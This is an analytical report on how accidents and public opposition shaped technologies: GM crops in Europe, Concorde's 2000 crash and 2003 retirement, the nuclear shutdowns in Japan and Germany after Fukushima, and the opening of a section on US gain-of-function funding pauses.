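The German chemical company BASF spent 13 years seeking approval for Amflora, a potato that produces starch for industry. Opposition in Germany was so strong that its test sites needed constant guards. In January 2012 BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant science business to North Carolina and close sites in Germany and Sweden. DW's *Giving in?* (2012) quotes a board member who saw no business sense in "products exclusively for cultivation in this market". A year later BASF also dropped its European applications for GM potatoes (BASF, 2013).

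### Patents and papers

The patent evidence is mixed. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, reports that patent filings in crop biotechnology grew more slowly in the EU than in the United States. But the gap began to widen in 1995, three years before the halt, and WIPO says it can't be certain that the halt was responsible.

The European Patent Office's *Insight into plant biotechnology* reports that applicants from the office's member countries filed 59% of its plant biotechnology applications in 2025, while US applicants filed 30%. European activity was at its highest level yet. This is evidence that Europe did not abandon the field, but European applicants have an obvious reason to file at their own patent office, and the category covers more than GM crops. European Scientist's *The place of Europe in the new plant breeding landscape* finds that Europe is far behind China and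 the United States in patents on crops edited with CRISPR, the most widely used gene-editing tool.

European scientists did better in publishing than in patenting. *Use of CRISPR systems in plant genome editing* counted 22 papers on agricultural uses from China between 2014 and 2017, ten from the United States and nine from Europe. These small numbers suggest that European laboratories kept up with American ones in research but fell behind in commercial inventions.

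Europe's halt may have discouraged research elsewhere too. In UC Davis' *Regulatory Woes Blocked Flow of Agbiotech Innovations*, Gregory Graff and his colleagues say they traced 558 attempts to improve the quality of crops, such as by making them more nutritious. Progress levelled off around 1998 and then declined. They link this to the European halt and its influence on other regulators. An industry body paid for part of the work. The timing is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Lheureux and Menrad found that European trials of such traits were declining from 1995. They saw a similar decline in America and thought it reflected the difficulty of developing and marketing these crops.

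### When research depends on sales

A GM plant takes 8 to 12 years of research and development to reach the market, so a company has to guess what regulators will allow a decade ahead. Suppose, as an illustration, that testing a crop costs €10 million and that the crop would earn €50 million in Europe if approved. With a 50% chance of approval, the company can expect to earn €25 million, so it should run the tests. If the chance falls to 10%, it can expect only €5 million and should stop. But if the crop also has a 50% chance of earning €50 million in America, the expected total is €30 million, and the research should continue even though approval in Europe is unlikely.

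BASF behaved much as this reasoning predicts. After European opposition left it without customers there, the company ended work on products meant only for European fields, including Amflora. But it kept research going in Ghent and Berlin on crops that would grow on other continents, according to Potato Business' *BASF to concentrate plant biotechnology activities on main markets in America*.

Spain seems to fit as well. It grows more GM crops than any other EU country and hosted almost half of the EU's field trials from 2002 to mid-2020. Its share of trials is somewhat inflated because Spain requires a new notification every year.

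Gene therapy had no sales in 1999, and much of its funding did not depend on early sales. Hanna and colleagues credit America's lead in the field partly to public funding from the National Institutes of Health and to private foundations. Researchers were also working on many diseases with several kinds of vector, so most of the field could continue when one vector caused problems. Almost two-thirds of the trials up to 2015 were for cancer.

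The contrast between gene therapy and modified crops is weaker evidence than BASF's choices, because the two differ in too many other ways. Desperately ill patients wanted gene therapy, while European shoppers had little to gain from insect-resistant maize. The FDA's 2003 ban was also much narrower and shorter than Europe's halt on crops.

Public money doesn't protect research if the politicians who control it share the public's objections. In Italy, Ricroch and colleagues report, hostile media coverage made GM research so unpopular that both public and private funding gradually fell to zero. Protesters can also stop research directly. In *How to eat an idea*, a plant scientist recalls vandals attacking trials at Rothamsted, a British research institute, in the late 1990s. Trials by European research institutes and universities fell from roughly 28 a year to 17 between 2002 and 2007, as the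 companies were coming back. The Commission's review suggests this was partly because costs were rising and GM plants were no longer at the cutting edge of science.

### Europe's new law on gene-edited plants

Europe is now relaxing its rules for some newer techniques. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the GM laws. Even so, Testbiotech counts about 100 field trials of edited plants in Europe, including Britain, since 2016. Britain has loosened its own rules since leaving the EU.

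The EU adopted a regulation on edited plants on 17 June 2026. It came into force on 16 July but will not apply until 17 July 2028, and the European Commission says edited plants remain subject to the GM rules until then. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) sets out two categories. Plants with a few changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will be exempt from most of the GM rules, though their seed must carry a label and organic farmers may not use them. Plants with more extensive changes will still need a risk assessment and authorisation, and member states may ban farmers from growing them.

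Researchers seem to have anticipated the change. Ricroch and colleagues found that all the recent EU trials of edited plants would fall into the lighter category. If expected sales drive research, company trials should increase well before 2028. The increase may be modest, however, because the lighter category excludes plants that tolerate herbicides or produce known insecticides. Herbicide tolerance alone made up 42% of the traits developers tested in European fields between 1991 and 2001.

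## Concorde: the crash of 2000 and the retirement of 2003

Concorde was an Anglo-French airliner that carried about 100 passengers at twice the speed of sound and crossed the Atlantic in just over three hours. It began commercial service in 1976. On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde crashed just outside Paris, killing 113 people. Air France and British Airways (BA), the only airlines that owned Concordes, had their aircraft modified and resumed flights in November 2001. They retired Concorde in 2003.

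Concorde production had stopped some 20 years before the crash, so the crash could end only a small existing fleet. In December 1967, 16 airlines held options on 74 Concordes, according to a timeline from the aviation news site FlightGlobal. Pan American cancelled its six in 1973, and only BA and Air France took delivery of any, seven each. The last of the 14 reached Air France in October 1980. Air France broke one up in 1994, which left 13 on the day of the crash.

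### Flight 4590

France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, traced the crash to a 435-millimetre metal strip on the runway (*Accident on 25 July 2000 at La Patte d'Oie in Gonesse*, 2002). The strip had fallen from an engine cover on a Continental Airlines DC-10 that took off five minutes before the Concorde. It was titanium, although the manufacturer specified stainless steel, and a mechanic in Houston had fitted it 16 days earlier.

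The Concorde was already going too fast to stop safely when a tyre on its left landing gear ran over the strip and burst. A piece of the tyre weighing about 4.5 kilograms probably hit the underside of the wing. The BEA concluded that the impact pushed in the skin of a full fuel tank, and that the displaced fuel then forced out another section of skin, about 32 centimetres square.

The leaking fuel caught fire within about a second. Both left engines lost power, and the landing gear would not retract. The aircraft flew for about a minute at around 200 feet, unable to climb or speed up, and then crashed onto a hotel in Gonesse. The crash killed all 109 people aboard and four on the ground. The BEA found that the fire had damaged the structure so badly that the Concorde would have crashed even with all four engines working.

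Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch accepted the general sequence but disagreed with the BEA about what lit the fuel. The BEA thought it could have been either an electric arc from damaged cables in the landing gear bay or contact with hot engine parts further back. The British investigators thought the arc more likely, because arcs had reliably lit fuel in tests. A flame starting at the engines would have had to travel forwards against air moving at 90 metres a second, and burning kerosene spreads at no more than 6 metres a second. The British case looks stronger, although nobody identified the cables in the wreckage.

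The British also complained that the French judicial authorities, who were running a separate criminal inquiry, had restricted their access to evidence and delayed necessary safety work. The BEA found two further errors at Air France. Mechanics had left a spacer out of the left landing gear a week before the crash, and the aircraft was about a ton overweight. The BEA concluded that the missing spacer had not contributed to the accident and that the extra weight had a negligible effect on the takeoff.

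Burst tyres were a known problem on Concorde before the crash. The BEA counted 57 earlier cases of burst or deflated tyres. In six of them debris punctured a fuel tank, but none caused a fire. After the worst case, at Washington in 1979, the manufacturer Aérospatiale found that the danger was greater than anyone had assumed when regulators approved the aircraft. Regulators ordered stronger wheels and tyres, but engineers decided after further tests that the underside of the wings did not need protection.

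The BEA says nobody could have predicted the accident in 2000. That is fair about how the tank broke, which investigators had never seen on a civil aircraft. But the 1979 study had examined whether a burst tyre could start a fuel fire and rated the risk as limited.

The courts took 12 years to decide who was to blame. In 2010 a court in Pontoise convicted Continental and its mechanic, John Taylor, of manslaughter. It also ordered EADS, the successor to Concorde's French manufacturer, to pay 30% of the damages awarded to individuals (TGI Pontoise, 2010). An appeal court in Versailles overturned the manslaughter convictions in November 2012 but, according to VOA, still held that the strip had led to the crash. DW's *Concorde verdict overturned* (2012) reports that Continental still had to pay Air France €1 million in civil damages.

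### Fifteen months on the ground

Air France stopped flying Concorde on the day of the crash. British Airways kept flying it for three weeks, until the British and French authorities withdrew the certificate of airworthiness that Concorde needed to carry passengers.

The main modification was to line the fuel tanks with Kevlar and rubber. FlightGlobal reports that each aircraft needed more than 100 liners, which would reduce a ruptured tank's leak from about 100 litres a second to half a litre. Michelin developed tyres that were much harder for debris to damage. Engineers also put steel armour around the cables that the British investigators suspected of igniting the fuel.

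The first BA aircraft took six months to modify, partly because workers had built each Concorde more or less by hand and standard-size liners did not fit. Later ones took 60 to 70 days. BA spent £17 million on the safety work and another £14 million on new cabins, which it had begun developing before the crash.

The authorities approved the modified aircraft on 5 September 2001, six days before the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington. Both airlines resumed flights to New York on 7 November. BA's first flights were more than 70% full, and observers believed the airline needed to fill only about 40 of the 100 seats to break even.

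### What Concorde cost to run

Concorde had always been expensive to fly. Flight 4590 carried 100 passengers and set out with 95 tonnes of fuel, which made up just over half the aircraft's total weight. Concorde cost about eight times as much per passenger-kilometre as a Boeing 777, according to Creedy (2018), in *Concorde decision was the right one, says former BA boss*. Fares were high as a result, and the standard return between London and New York was £6,636 in July 2000, according to BBC News' *Ageing luxury jet* (2000).

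The fleet was also too small to spread its fixed costs widely. Doyle, writing in Flight International in 1996, reports that each BA Concorde flew 900 to 1,100 hours a year, while a Boeing 747 might fly 4,000 to 5,000. Spare parts had to come in tiny batches. When BA damaged the movable nose of one aircraft in 1995, a new nose would have cost about £2 million, so the airline took one from a Concorde in storage.

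New safety rules unrelated to burst tyres were expensive for the same reason. A secure cockpit door cost as little as $25,000 for a Boeing but $300,000 for a Concorde, according to FlightGlobal. Air France sources told Learmount and Mackenzie that terrain-warning systems and other compulsory upgrades would cost $40 million for its four operational aircraft, or $10 million each.

### Passenger numbers before and after

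The airlines could cover these costs as long as enough people paid the fare. The table combines figures from Rod Eddington, BA's chief executive at the time of the retirement, in Travel Weekly's *Concorde terror risk*; from the French government, in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 20044*; and from press reports.

| Flights to New York | British Airways | Air France |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | Two a day, about 75% full | Seven a week, over 62% full |
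| After the return | One a day; over 70% full at first, later just under half | Five a week, about 50% full on average |
| March–April 2003 | About 20 passengers on the day BA announced the retirement | Under 30% full in March |

Passenger numbers fell by more than the share of seats filled, because both airlines were also flying less often. With 100 seats on each aircraft, BA went from about 150 passengers a day in each direction to about 50, a drop of two-thirds. Air France went from roughly 434 a week to 250, a drop of 42%. Creedy writes that flights with around 20 passengers were fairly common by the end, which is hard to reconcile with a half-full average unless bookings collapsed very late. They may have, since Air France's chief executive, Jean-Cyril Spinetta, said its flights were about half full until the Iraq war began in March 2003 and only 20% full afterwards.

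Fear of another crash doesn't explain this pattern well. BA had not had an accident, yet it lost a larger share of its passengers than Air France did before the war. Its flights were fullest just after Concorde returned to service, when the crash was most recent, though some of those early passengers may have been enthusiasts who had waited more than a year to fly.

The fall in business travel explains much more. Demand for BA's premium fares was down 37% by April 2003, according to Mike Bannister, who ran its Concorde operations. If Concorde's passenger numbers had fallen by the same percentage, BA would still have had about 95 a day instead of about 50. Creedy attributes part of BA's loss to the long absence, and Eddington also blamed a fear that terrorists would target an aircraft full of famous and wealthy people. The crash caused the absence, so BA probably lost some customers because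 of the crash even if few of them were afraid of burst tyres.

### The announcements of April 2003

Both airlines announced the retirement on 10 April 2003, in statements that did not mention the crash. British Airways' *Concorde announcement* (2003) said that revenue was falling, maintenance costs were rising, and talks with Airbus, by then responsible for supporting Concorde, had confirmed the need for a bigger maintenance programme. Eddington said the decision rested on a long-term trend and was not a direct result of the war. Air France (2003) gave similar reasons but put more emphasis on the drop in business traffic in recent months.

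Airbus's president, Noël Forgeard, told both airlines' customers that he understood and respected the decision to retire Concorde, and promised full support until the last flight. But three weeks later BA's chairman, Lord Marshall, said that Airbus had refused to support the aircraft after October and that BA might otherwise have considered continuing (Webster, 2003, *BA chief blames French for killing off Concorde*). He thought Airbus would have found it much harder to refuse if Air France had stood with BA.

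Marshall had a motive for blaming the French, because Richard Branson of Virgin Atlantic was publicly offering to take over BA's Concordes. BA had also shelved the modifications to its last two aircraft before it met Airbus and Air France to discuss future costs, which suggests that its commitment was weakening. But BA could not fly Concorde without parts, and Air France's departure would have left it to pay alone for engineering support that the two airlines had shared.

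Airbus had told BA to expect an extra £40 million of maintenance over the next two to five years. With one return flight a day, or about 730 one-way flights a year, that came to roughly £11,000 to £27,000 per flight. Half the standard return fare was about £3,300, so each flight would have needed three to eight more full-fare passengers to cover this. If a flight had previously broken even with 40 passengers, it would now have needed 43 to 48, and BA was selling just under half its seats.

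This estimate is rough, because the break-even figure comes from outside observers and not everyone paid the standard fare. Still, it suggests that BA was close to breaking even until early 2003, and that Jock Lowe, its former Concorde commercial manager, was not being absurd when he told The Times that BA could make a profit for several more years. He cited the rush for tickets after the announcement, but that is weak evidence, because BA was selling them at a discount to people who knew it was their last chance to fly on Concorde.

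Air France was in a worse position. Its maintenance costs had risen by 72%, and in 2002 eight of its 590 Concorde flights, or about one in 74, turned back, diverted or abandoned takeoff, according to an answer by the transport minister in the Assemblée nationale. On 19 February 2003 one of its Concordes leaked 16 tonnes of fuel over the Atlantic from a cracked pipe and had to land in Halifax, Canada. Engineering sources told Learmount and Mackenzie that the incident was a key factor in the airline's decision to stop flying Concorde. Air France denied any connection and blamed operating costs.

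Air France flew its last passengers on 31 May 2003, and BA flew its last on 24 October.

### Whether the crash ended Concorde

Michigan Public (2023) gives the popular account, in which the crash did lasting damage to confidence and the September 2001 attacks added to it. The best evidence for blaming the crash comes from Air France's Spinetta, who said that Concorde had been profitable until the accident and never was again. Before July 2000, neither Air France nor BA showed any sign of wanting to retire it. BA was developing new cabins, which it probably would not have done if it had expected to retire the aircraft within two or three years.

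Concorde was a commercial failure for its manufacturers, who sold 14 aircraft after hoping for at least 74. But an airline that already owns its aircraft only has to cover the cost of flying them, and BA's Concorde flights were three-quarters full in 2000. The Christian Science Monitor's *Continental Concord crash conviction overturned by French court* describes Concorde as a commercial failure that was already faltering, but "faltering" is wrong for BA's service.

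The economic explanation for Concorde's retirement becomes much stronger after September 2001. Even if Flight 4590 had landed safely in New York, premium travel would have fallen, the new cockpit doors would have been compulsory, and the aircraft would have kept aging. Airlines have kept flying other types of aircraft after fatal design faults, but manufacturers could spread the cost of fixing those faults over far more aircraft than the 12 remaining Concordes.

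Without the crash, BA would probably still have had enough passengers in 2003 to fill one flight a day. Air France is harder to judge. If its traffic had fallen by the same 37%, five flights a week would have been about 55% full, compared with the 50% it averaged before the war. That might not have been enough to pay for $10 million of upgrades to each aircraft. If Air France had retired its Concordes in 2003 anyway, BA would still have lost the support the two airlines shared, but it would have had more customers and a better reason to resist retirement.

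The crash seems to have brought forward a retirement that rising costs would have forced within the decade. It grounded both airlines' Concordes for 15 months and left Air France with a service that never made money again. This made it more likely that one airline would retire Concorde and force the other to do the same.

### How many years Concorde lost

Concorde's planned service life suggests how much longer it might have flown. Engineers measured its age in reference flights. A supersonic Atlantic crossing with a takeoff weight above 170 tonnes counted as one, and lighter, shorter flights counted as less. Regulators cautiously set the original limit at 6,700, about a third of the roughly 20,000 simulated flights a test airframe had completed without a major failure. In 1996 they agreed in principle to raise the limit to 8,500.

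Estimates of what this meant in years varied. In the mid-1990s, Learmount reported that BA's oldest Concorde could fly until at least 2005, and Doyle wrote that its youngest could last until about 2014. On the day of the crash, BBC News reported that the fleet was approved to fly until about 2006, but that both airlines hoped for another 14 or 15 years. FLYER (2003) reported that people had expected Concorde to stay in service until 2007.

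The later dates depend on the youngest aircraft. BA needed five Concordes, including a spare, to run two daily services to New York, so it would have had to cut back as the older ones reached their limit. The manufacturers thought much of the structure could last well past 8,500 flights, so more inspections or modifications could have extended the limit again, but somebody would have had to pay for them. Given the weak market after 2001, retirement between 2005 and 2007 seems more likely than in 2014.

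On that estimate, the crash shortened Concorde's service after 2003 by two to four years, in addition to the 15 months it was grounded. After service resumed, the two airlines together flew about 1,300 one-way flights a year, if BA's figure is based on its daily New York service. Two to four more years at that rate would have been about 2,600 to 5,300 flights. The grounding prevented roughly 2,700 more, based on the airlines' schedule before the crash.

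### No successor

The crash and retirement did not affect the development of a replacement, because hardly any was under way. Doyle noted in 1996 that BA and Air France could either keep Concorde flying or give up supersonic services. NASA had been working on a successor, the High-Speed Civil Transport, but EuroBusiness (2003) reports that technical, environmental and economic difficulties ended the programme in 1999, the year before the crash. Japan was still pursuing a design that would carry three times as many passengers as Concorde and fly twice as far, but its first unmanned test model crashed in July 2002.

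Concorde's retirement ended the world's only supersonic passenger service and the fastest commercial flights across the Atlantic. By 2018, companies such as Boom and Aerion were trying to revive supersonic travel with small airliners and business jets. Eddington hoped they would succeed, but he told Creedy that they faced the same two problems as Concorde, the sonic boom and the amount of fuel it takes to fly that fast.

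## Fukushima and the closures in Japan and Germany, 2011–2023

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused an accident at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. Within 14 months Japan had stopped all 54 of its reactors, which had supplied nearly 30% of the country's electricity. Germany, about 9,000 kilometres away, closed eight of its 17 reactors almost immediately and set a deadline for the rest.

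### Fukushima Daiichi and Onagawa

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan. Three of Fukushima Daiichi's six reactors were running, and they shut down automatically. As at Three Mile Island, the fuel kept giving off heat, so pumps had to keep water moving through the cores.

The plant then lost its power supplies one after another, as Bratt (2012) describes in *The Global Political Aftershocks of the Fukushima-Daiichi Nuclear Accident*. The earthquake cut off grid power, and diesel generators took over. About an hour later, a tsunami knocked out the generators serving the three reactors. That left only batteries. The water ruined some of them, and the rest soon ran down. Fuel melted in all three reactors, and hydrogen from the overheated fuel exploded and wrecked several buildings.

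The earthquake and tsunami killed about 20,000 people. Nobody died of radiation sickness, but more than 150,000 people left their homes, and the upheaval killed many who were old or ill.

Onagawa, about 120 kilometres up the coast, was the nuclear plant nearest the epicentre. According to the IAEA (2012), the shaking there was among the strongest at any plant and the tsunami caused some flooding, but Onagawa shut down safely. Inspectors found its structures "remarkably undamaged".

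Poberejsky and Gex point out that waves of similar height hit the Fukushima Daiichi and Onagawa plants. Fukushima Daiichi stood 10 metres above the sea behind a 5.7-metre wall, with unsealed generators in its basements. Onagawa stood on higher ground and, by their account, had a 14.7-metre sea wall. Onagawa may also have been lucky. The earthquake cut four of its five outside power lines, according to World Nuclear News' *Tohoku seeks Onagawa 2 restart*, but the fifth carried enough electricity to cool all three reactors.

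The chairman of a Japanese inquiry called Fukushima "a profoundly manmade disaster" that the people responsible should have foreseen. If he was right, Japan could have fixed the plants with low seawalls and badly placed generators and let the others run. But Onagawa, which had survived the same tsunami, did not produce electricity again until 2024.

### How Japan's reactors stayed off

In June 2010 the Japanese government planned to get half the country's electricity from nuclear power by 2030. In July 2011 Prime Minister Naoto Kan announced a gradual phase-out, but his chief cabinet secretary described the idea as Kan's private view. The next prime minister, Yoshihiko Noda, said that Japan would retire its reactors at the end of their lives and that building new ones was unrealistic, but parliament never passed a phase-out law.

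Japanese rules required each reactor to shut for inspection about every 13 months. Reactors normally restarted once inspected, but after the accident the government demanded extra safety tests first, and local leaders would not agree to restarts. The reactors therefore shut down one by one as their inspections fell due, and the last stopped on 5 May 2012. Two reactors at Ohi, in western Japan, restarted that July because the government feared power cuts. They shut for inspection in September 2013, and Japan then had no nuclear power for almost two years.

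Japan's old safety agency had belonged to the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. An independent Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced it in September 2012 and introduced new standards in July 2013. Owners had to reassess the earthquakes and tsunamis their plants might face, and add protected back-up power and cooling. The standards applied to existing reactors, which therefore needed very large upgrades. A shut-down reactor could not restart until the authority had approved the changes, and some owners scrapped their older reactors instead of paying for the upgrades.

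Owners also needed local consent, though no law requires it. Utilities have safety agreements with the prefectures and towns around their plants, and by custom they do not restart a reactor until the governor agrees. When Onagawa's owner applied to the regulator, for example, it also proposed talks with Miyagi Prefecture and two municipalities.

Residents could still challenge reactors in court. In March 2016, at the request of residents of the neighbouring prefecture, a court in Otsu ordered one running reactor at Takahama to shut down and another to stay off. A higher court lifted the order a year later. In December 2017 a court in Hiroshima stopped a reactor at Ikata because of the danger from a volcano about 130 kilometres away. All three reactors had passed the new regulator's review.

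Shinzo Abe, who became prime minister in December 2012, wanted to restart Japan's reactors. But each restart needed the agreement of the regulator and the prefectural governor, and the courts could still block it. Any one of them could keep a reactor shut without taking a position on nuclear power in general, so the shutdown could continue without the parliamentary majority that a ban would have needed.

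Japan's nuclear research shrank along with its use of nuclear power. Poberejsky and Gex report that by 2015 the country was spending half as much on nuclear research and development as it had in 2010.

### Electricity prices and deaths in Japan

Japan saved electricity by turning off air conditioners and moving factory work to nights and weekends. It replaced much of the remaining lost nuclear power with imported oil and gas, which Bratt estimates cost up to an extra $30 billion a year.

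*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates how many people died because electricity prices rose after Japan shut down its nuclear plants. Prices rose most in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power, by as much as 38%. The paper uses these regional differences to estimate how much people cut their electricity use, and whether more of them then died in very cold weather. It estimates about 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities, which hold 28% of Japan's population. It compares this with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and concludes that the shutdown contributed to more deaths than the accident did.

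The abstract of a later version leaves out that comparison, and a difference of 48 deaths is too small to rely on. Officials have since linked more than 2,300 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture to the aftermath of the disaster, though not all to the nuclear accident. But if the rest of Japan responded to prices as the 21 cities did, the national total would be nearly 4,600. Official appeals to save power must also have caused some of the fall in electricity use, and their effect is hard to separate from that of prices.

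Whether the shutdown was a mistake depends on the deaths it prevented as well as those it caused. Even with a perfect count of the deaths it caused, judging the shutdown would require estimating how likely another accident was at plants that had not yet improved their defences.

### Germany's reversal

Germany had decided to give up nuclear power long before Fukushima. In 2000 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the utilities to close every reactor by about 2022. A 2002 law enacted the agreement and banned new reactors. Angela Merkel, a Christian Democrat, became chancellor in 2005 but could not undo the deal while she governed with the Social Democrats. In 2010, with a different coalition partner, she extended the reactors' lives into the 2030s.

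Three days after the earthquake, Merkel's government suspended the extension of reactor lifetimes. It then ordered the oldest reactors offline, and by the end of May it had decided to close the whole fleet by 2022. Eight reactors never ran again. According to the schedule in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020), one more closed in each of 2015, 2017 and 2019. Three closed at the end of 2021. The government kept the last three running through the winter of 2022–23, after Russia had cut its gas supplies, and they closed on 15 April 2023.

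The accident's effect in Germany was political. German engineers learned little from it about their own reactors, which faced no comparable tsunami. Germans had campaigned against nuclear plants since the 1970s, many remembered the fallout from Chernobyl, and the Green Party had given the movement a place in government. About 250,000 people joined protests in the weeks after the accident. On 27 March the Christian Democrats lost Baden-Württemberg, a state they had governed for nearly 58 years, to a coalition led by the Greens. Merkel also had a policy ready, a version of the earlier law, which fits Birkland's view that accidents help people who already have a proposal.

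Two things reduced the reactor owners' incentive to fight the closures. When Merkel extended the reactors' lives, she also imposed a tax on their fuel, which would have taken much of the extra profit. The four companies that owned the reactors also owned coal plants. Jarvis and colleagues estimate that the closures cut annual profits from nuclear plants by $1.6 billion but raised those from coal plants, including plants burning lignite, a low-grade coal, by about $0.7 billion.

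The accident's effect in Germany depends on how long the 2010 extension would otherwise have lasted. The last German reactor closed a few months later than planned under the original deal, so if a later government would have restored that deal anyway, the accident's main effect was to close the older reactors early. But the Social Democrats and Greens did not govern together again until December 2021. Without the accident, the extension could well have survived until then, and a government facing the gas crisis of 2022 might have kept it. The accident did not stop any new reactors in Germany, because none were on the way. The country had not opened one since 1989.

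### What the German closures cost

To estimate the cost of Germany's phase-out, Jarvis and colleagues trained a computer model on hourly data about German power plants. The model predicts how much each plant would produce given demand, fuel prices, and wind and solar output. They ran it with the closed reactors still operating and without them, and took the difference as the effect of the phase-out. Unlike a synthetic control, this method needs no comparison countries.

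The 2020 version of the study, which covers the years to 2017, estimates that the German closures removed an average of 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced just over half of it, imports about a fifth and gas about a sixth. The study also estimates that wholesale electricity prices rose by 3.9% and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

| Effect of the phase-out, 2020 version | $ billion a year |
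|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Climate damage | 1.8 |
| Higher operating costs | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Avoided accident and waste costs | −0.2 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | 12.2 |

The final version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), lowers the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Most of it still comes from deaths caused by air pollution, the least certain item. In the 2020 version, a second method based on pollution monitor readings gave a value of $4.3 billion a year for these deaths, half the main estimate. Valuing each life at $3 million instead of $7.9 million would have cut the 2020 total to $6.4 billion.

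The closures may have pushed Germany to build wind and solar power faster, which would lower their estimated cost. When Jarvis and colleagues assumed that the phase-out led to an extra 30 terawatt-hours of renewable electricity a year by 2017, their estimate fell only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. Their estimate of the climate damage may also be too high, because the European Union caps emissions from power plants and some of Germany's extra emissions may have displaced emissions elsewhere.

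WePlanet (2026), a campaign group that supports nuclear power, gives a much larger estimate of 24,000 premature deaths from all 17 closures. It assumes that coal replaced 98% of the lost electricity until 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the hourly data. Its figures imply 30 deaths per terawatt-hour lost, compared with about 21 in the 2020 version of the study. At the lower rate, the total would be nearer 17,000.

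### The value of avoiding an accident

The phase-out also reduced the chance of a nuclear accident in Germany, but the value of that reduction is much harder to estimate than the price of coal. The table's figure of $0.2 billion a year comes from earlier studies, which put the cost of accidents and waste at €1 to €4 per megawatt-hour. Even at about ten times that rate, the benefit would be only $2 billion a year.

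Jarvis and colleagues also asked how likely an accident would have to be for the phase-out to break even. They assumed that it brought closures forward by ten years, which gave 21 years of lost output from 2011 to 2032, and used a high estimate of what Fukushima cost Japan:

break-even probability = cost of the phase-out ÷ cost of one accident = $250 billion ÷ $750 billion ≈ 33%.

With the lower costs in the final version, the same calculation gives roughly 10% to 25%. One estimate cited in the paper gives a 50% chance of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so if they were as risky as the average, the chance of such an accident there over 21 years was at most about 1%.

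An accident in Germany might have cost more than the one at Fukushima, where the wind carried most of the radioactive material out to sea. But on these figures, the phase-out would break even only if a German accident cost at least ten times as much as Fukushima. People may reasonably pay extra to avoid a rare catastrophe, as they do when they buy insurance, but Jarvis and colleagues think only extreme caution would justify this price.

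In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) suggests that many did not know its costs, partly because it is hard to trace a death from air pollution to a particular power plant. *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2020) compares this with transport, where plane and train crashes provoke stronger emotions than road accidents, which kill far more people.

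### China's pause and Bratt's thesis

Five days after the earthquake, China stopped approving new reactors and began a nationwide safety review, while work continued on most of those it had already approved. In early 2012 it had 26 reactors under construction, more than any other country. It resumed approvals in October 2012, but only for a small number of coastal sites and under stricter safety standards. The pause lasted about 19 months and did not show in the number of reactors in operation, because so many were already under construction.

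In June 2012, the Canadian political scientist Bratt argued that Fukushima had strengthened existing tendencies in every country except Japan. He compared the five countries that had chosen to phase out nuclear power (Japan, Germany, Switzerland, Italy and Belgium) with 30 that were keeping, expanding or starting it.

| Average | Phasing out | Keeping, expanding or starting |
|---|---|---|
| Public support for nuclear power, May 2011 | 30.0% | 39.4% |
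| Nuclear share of electricity, 2011 | 26.1% | 20.2% |
| Reactors in operation | 14.2 | 11.9 |
| Reactors under construction | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Freedom score (1 is most free, 7 least) | 1.1 | 2.7 |

Bratt gives weight to public opinion, but the survey took place two months after the accident. The accident may therefore have caused the low support, so the survey can't show what a country was inclined to do beforehand. He considers the number of reactors inconclusive, yet the construction figures are some of the best evidence for his thesis. The five countries averaged 0.4 reactors under construction, which means two reactors in total, both in Japan. The other four countries were not building any when they decided to stop.

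Three of the five countries, Germany, Italy and Belgium, had also chosen a phase-out before. Italy had done so after Chernobyl and Belgium in 2003. In all three, a government had tried to reverse the policy in the two years before Fukushima, and the accident ended those attempts. Switzerland fits this pattern less well, because a vote there in February 2011 had favoured replacing old reactors.

Almost any outcome could have confirmed Bratt's thesis, which weakens it. Germany had both a strong anti-nuclear movement and a new law to keep its reactors running. If Merkel had kept that law, Bratt could also have called her decision the continuation of an existing tendency.

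Some of Bratt's 30 countries later changed course. Lithuania was planning a new reactor when he wrote, but its voters rejected the project in October 2012. South Korea announced a phase-out and then put it on hold. China supports his case better, since it had a large building programme before the accident and resumed it within two years.

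## Laboratory accidents and the American pause on gain-of-function funding, 2011–2026

European research on modified crops shrank because companies could no longer expect to sell them, whereas the American government stopped one kind of virus research directly. In October 2014 it paused federal funding for experiments that could make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause three years later. In 2025 it ordered a second halt that covered far more organisms.

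The experiments belong to gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of this research is uncontroversial. The dispute is about experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease.

### The ferret experiments

H5N1 bird flu sometimes infects people but does not spread easily between them. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made the virus more contagious in ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. Ron Fouchier led the team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one at the University of Wisconsin. Papers published in 2012 showed that the altered viruses could pass between ferrets through the air.

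Many scientists thought the knowledge from gain-of-function experiments was not worth the risk that a virus would escape. Flu researchers agreed to a voluntary moratorium in early 2012, and no accident had prompted it. The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reports that it lasted about a year. After it ended, the US government continued to fund the experiments.

### Three incidents in federal laboratories

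In June 2014 an Atlanta laboratory of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, was testing a faster way to identify bacteria. The CDC (2014) found that a scientist had tried to kill anthrax bacteria with a chemical treatment that another laboratory used on Brucella. Unlike Brucella, anthrax bacteria form spores, which are much harder to kill. The scientist checked the treated samples for growth after 24 hours instead of the recommended 48, saw none, and moved the material to laboratories with weaker containment.

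The staff meant to sterilise the test plates and throw them away, but the scientist had trouble opening the steriliser door and put them back in the incubator. Eight days after the experiment, a colleague found anthrax growing on one of them. The CDC concluded that nobody would have discovered the mistake if the door had opened.

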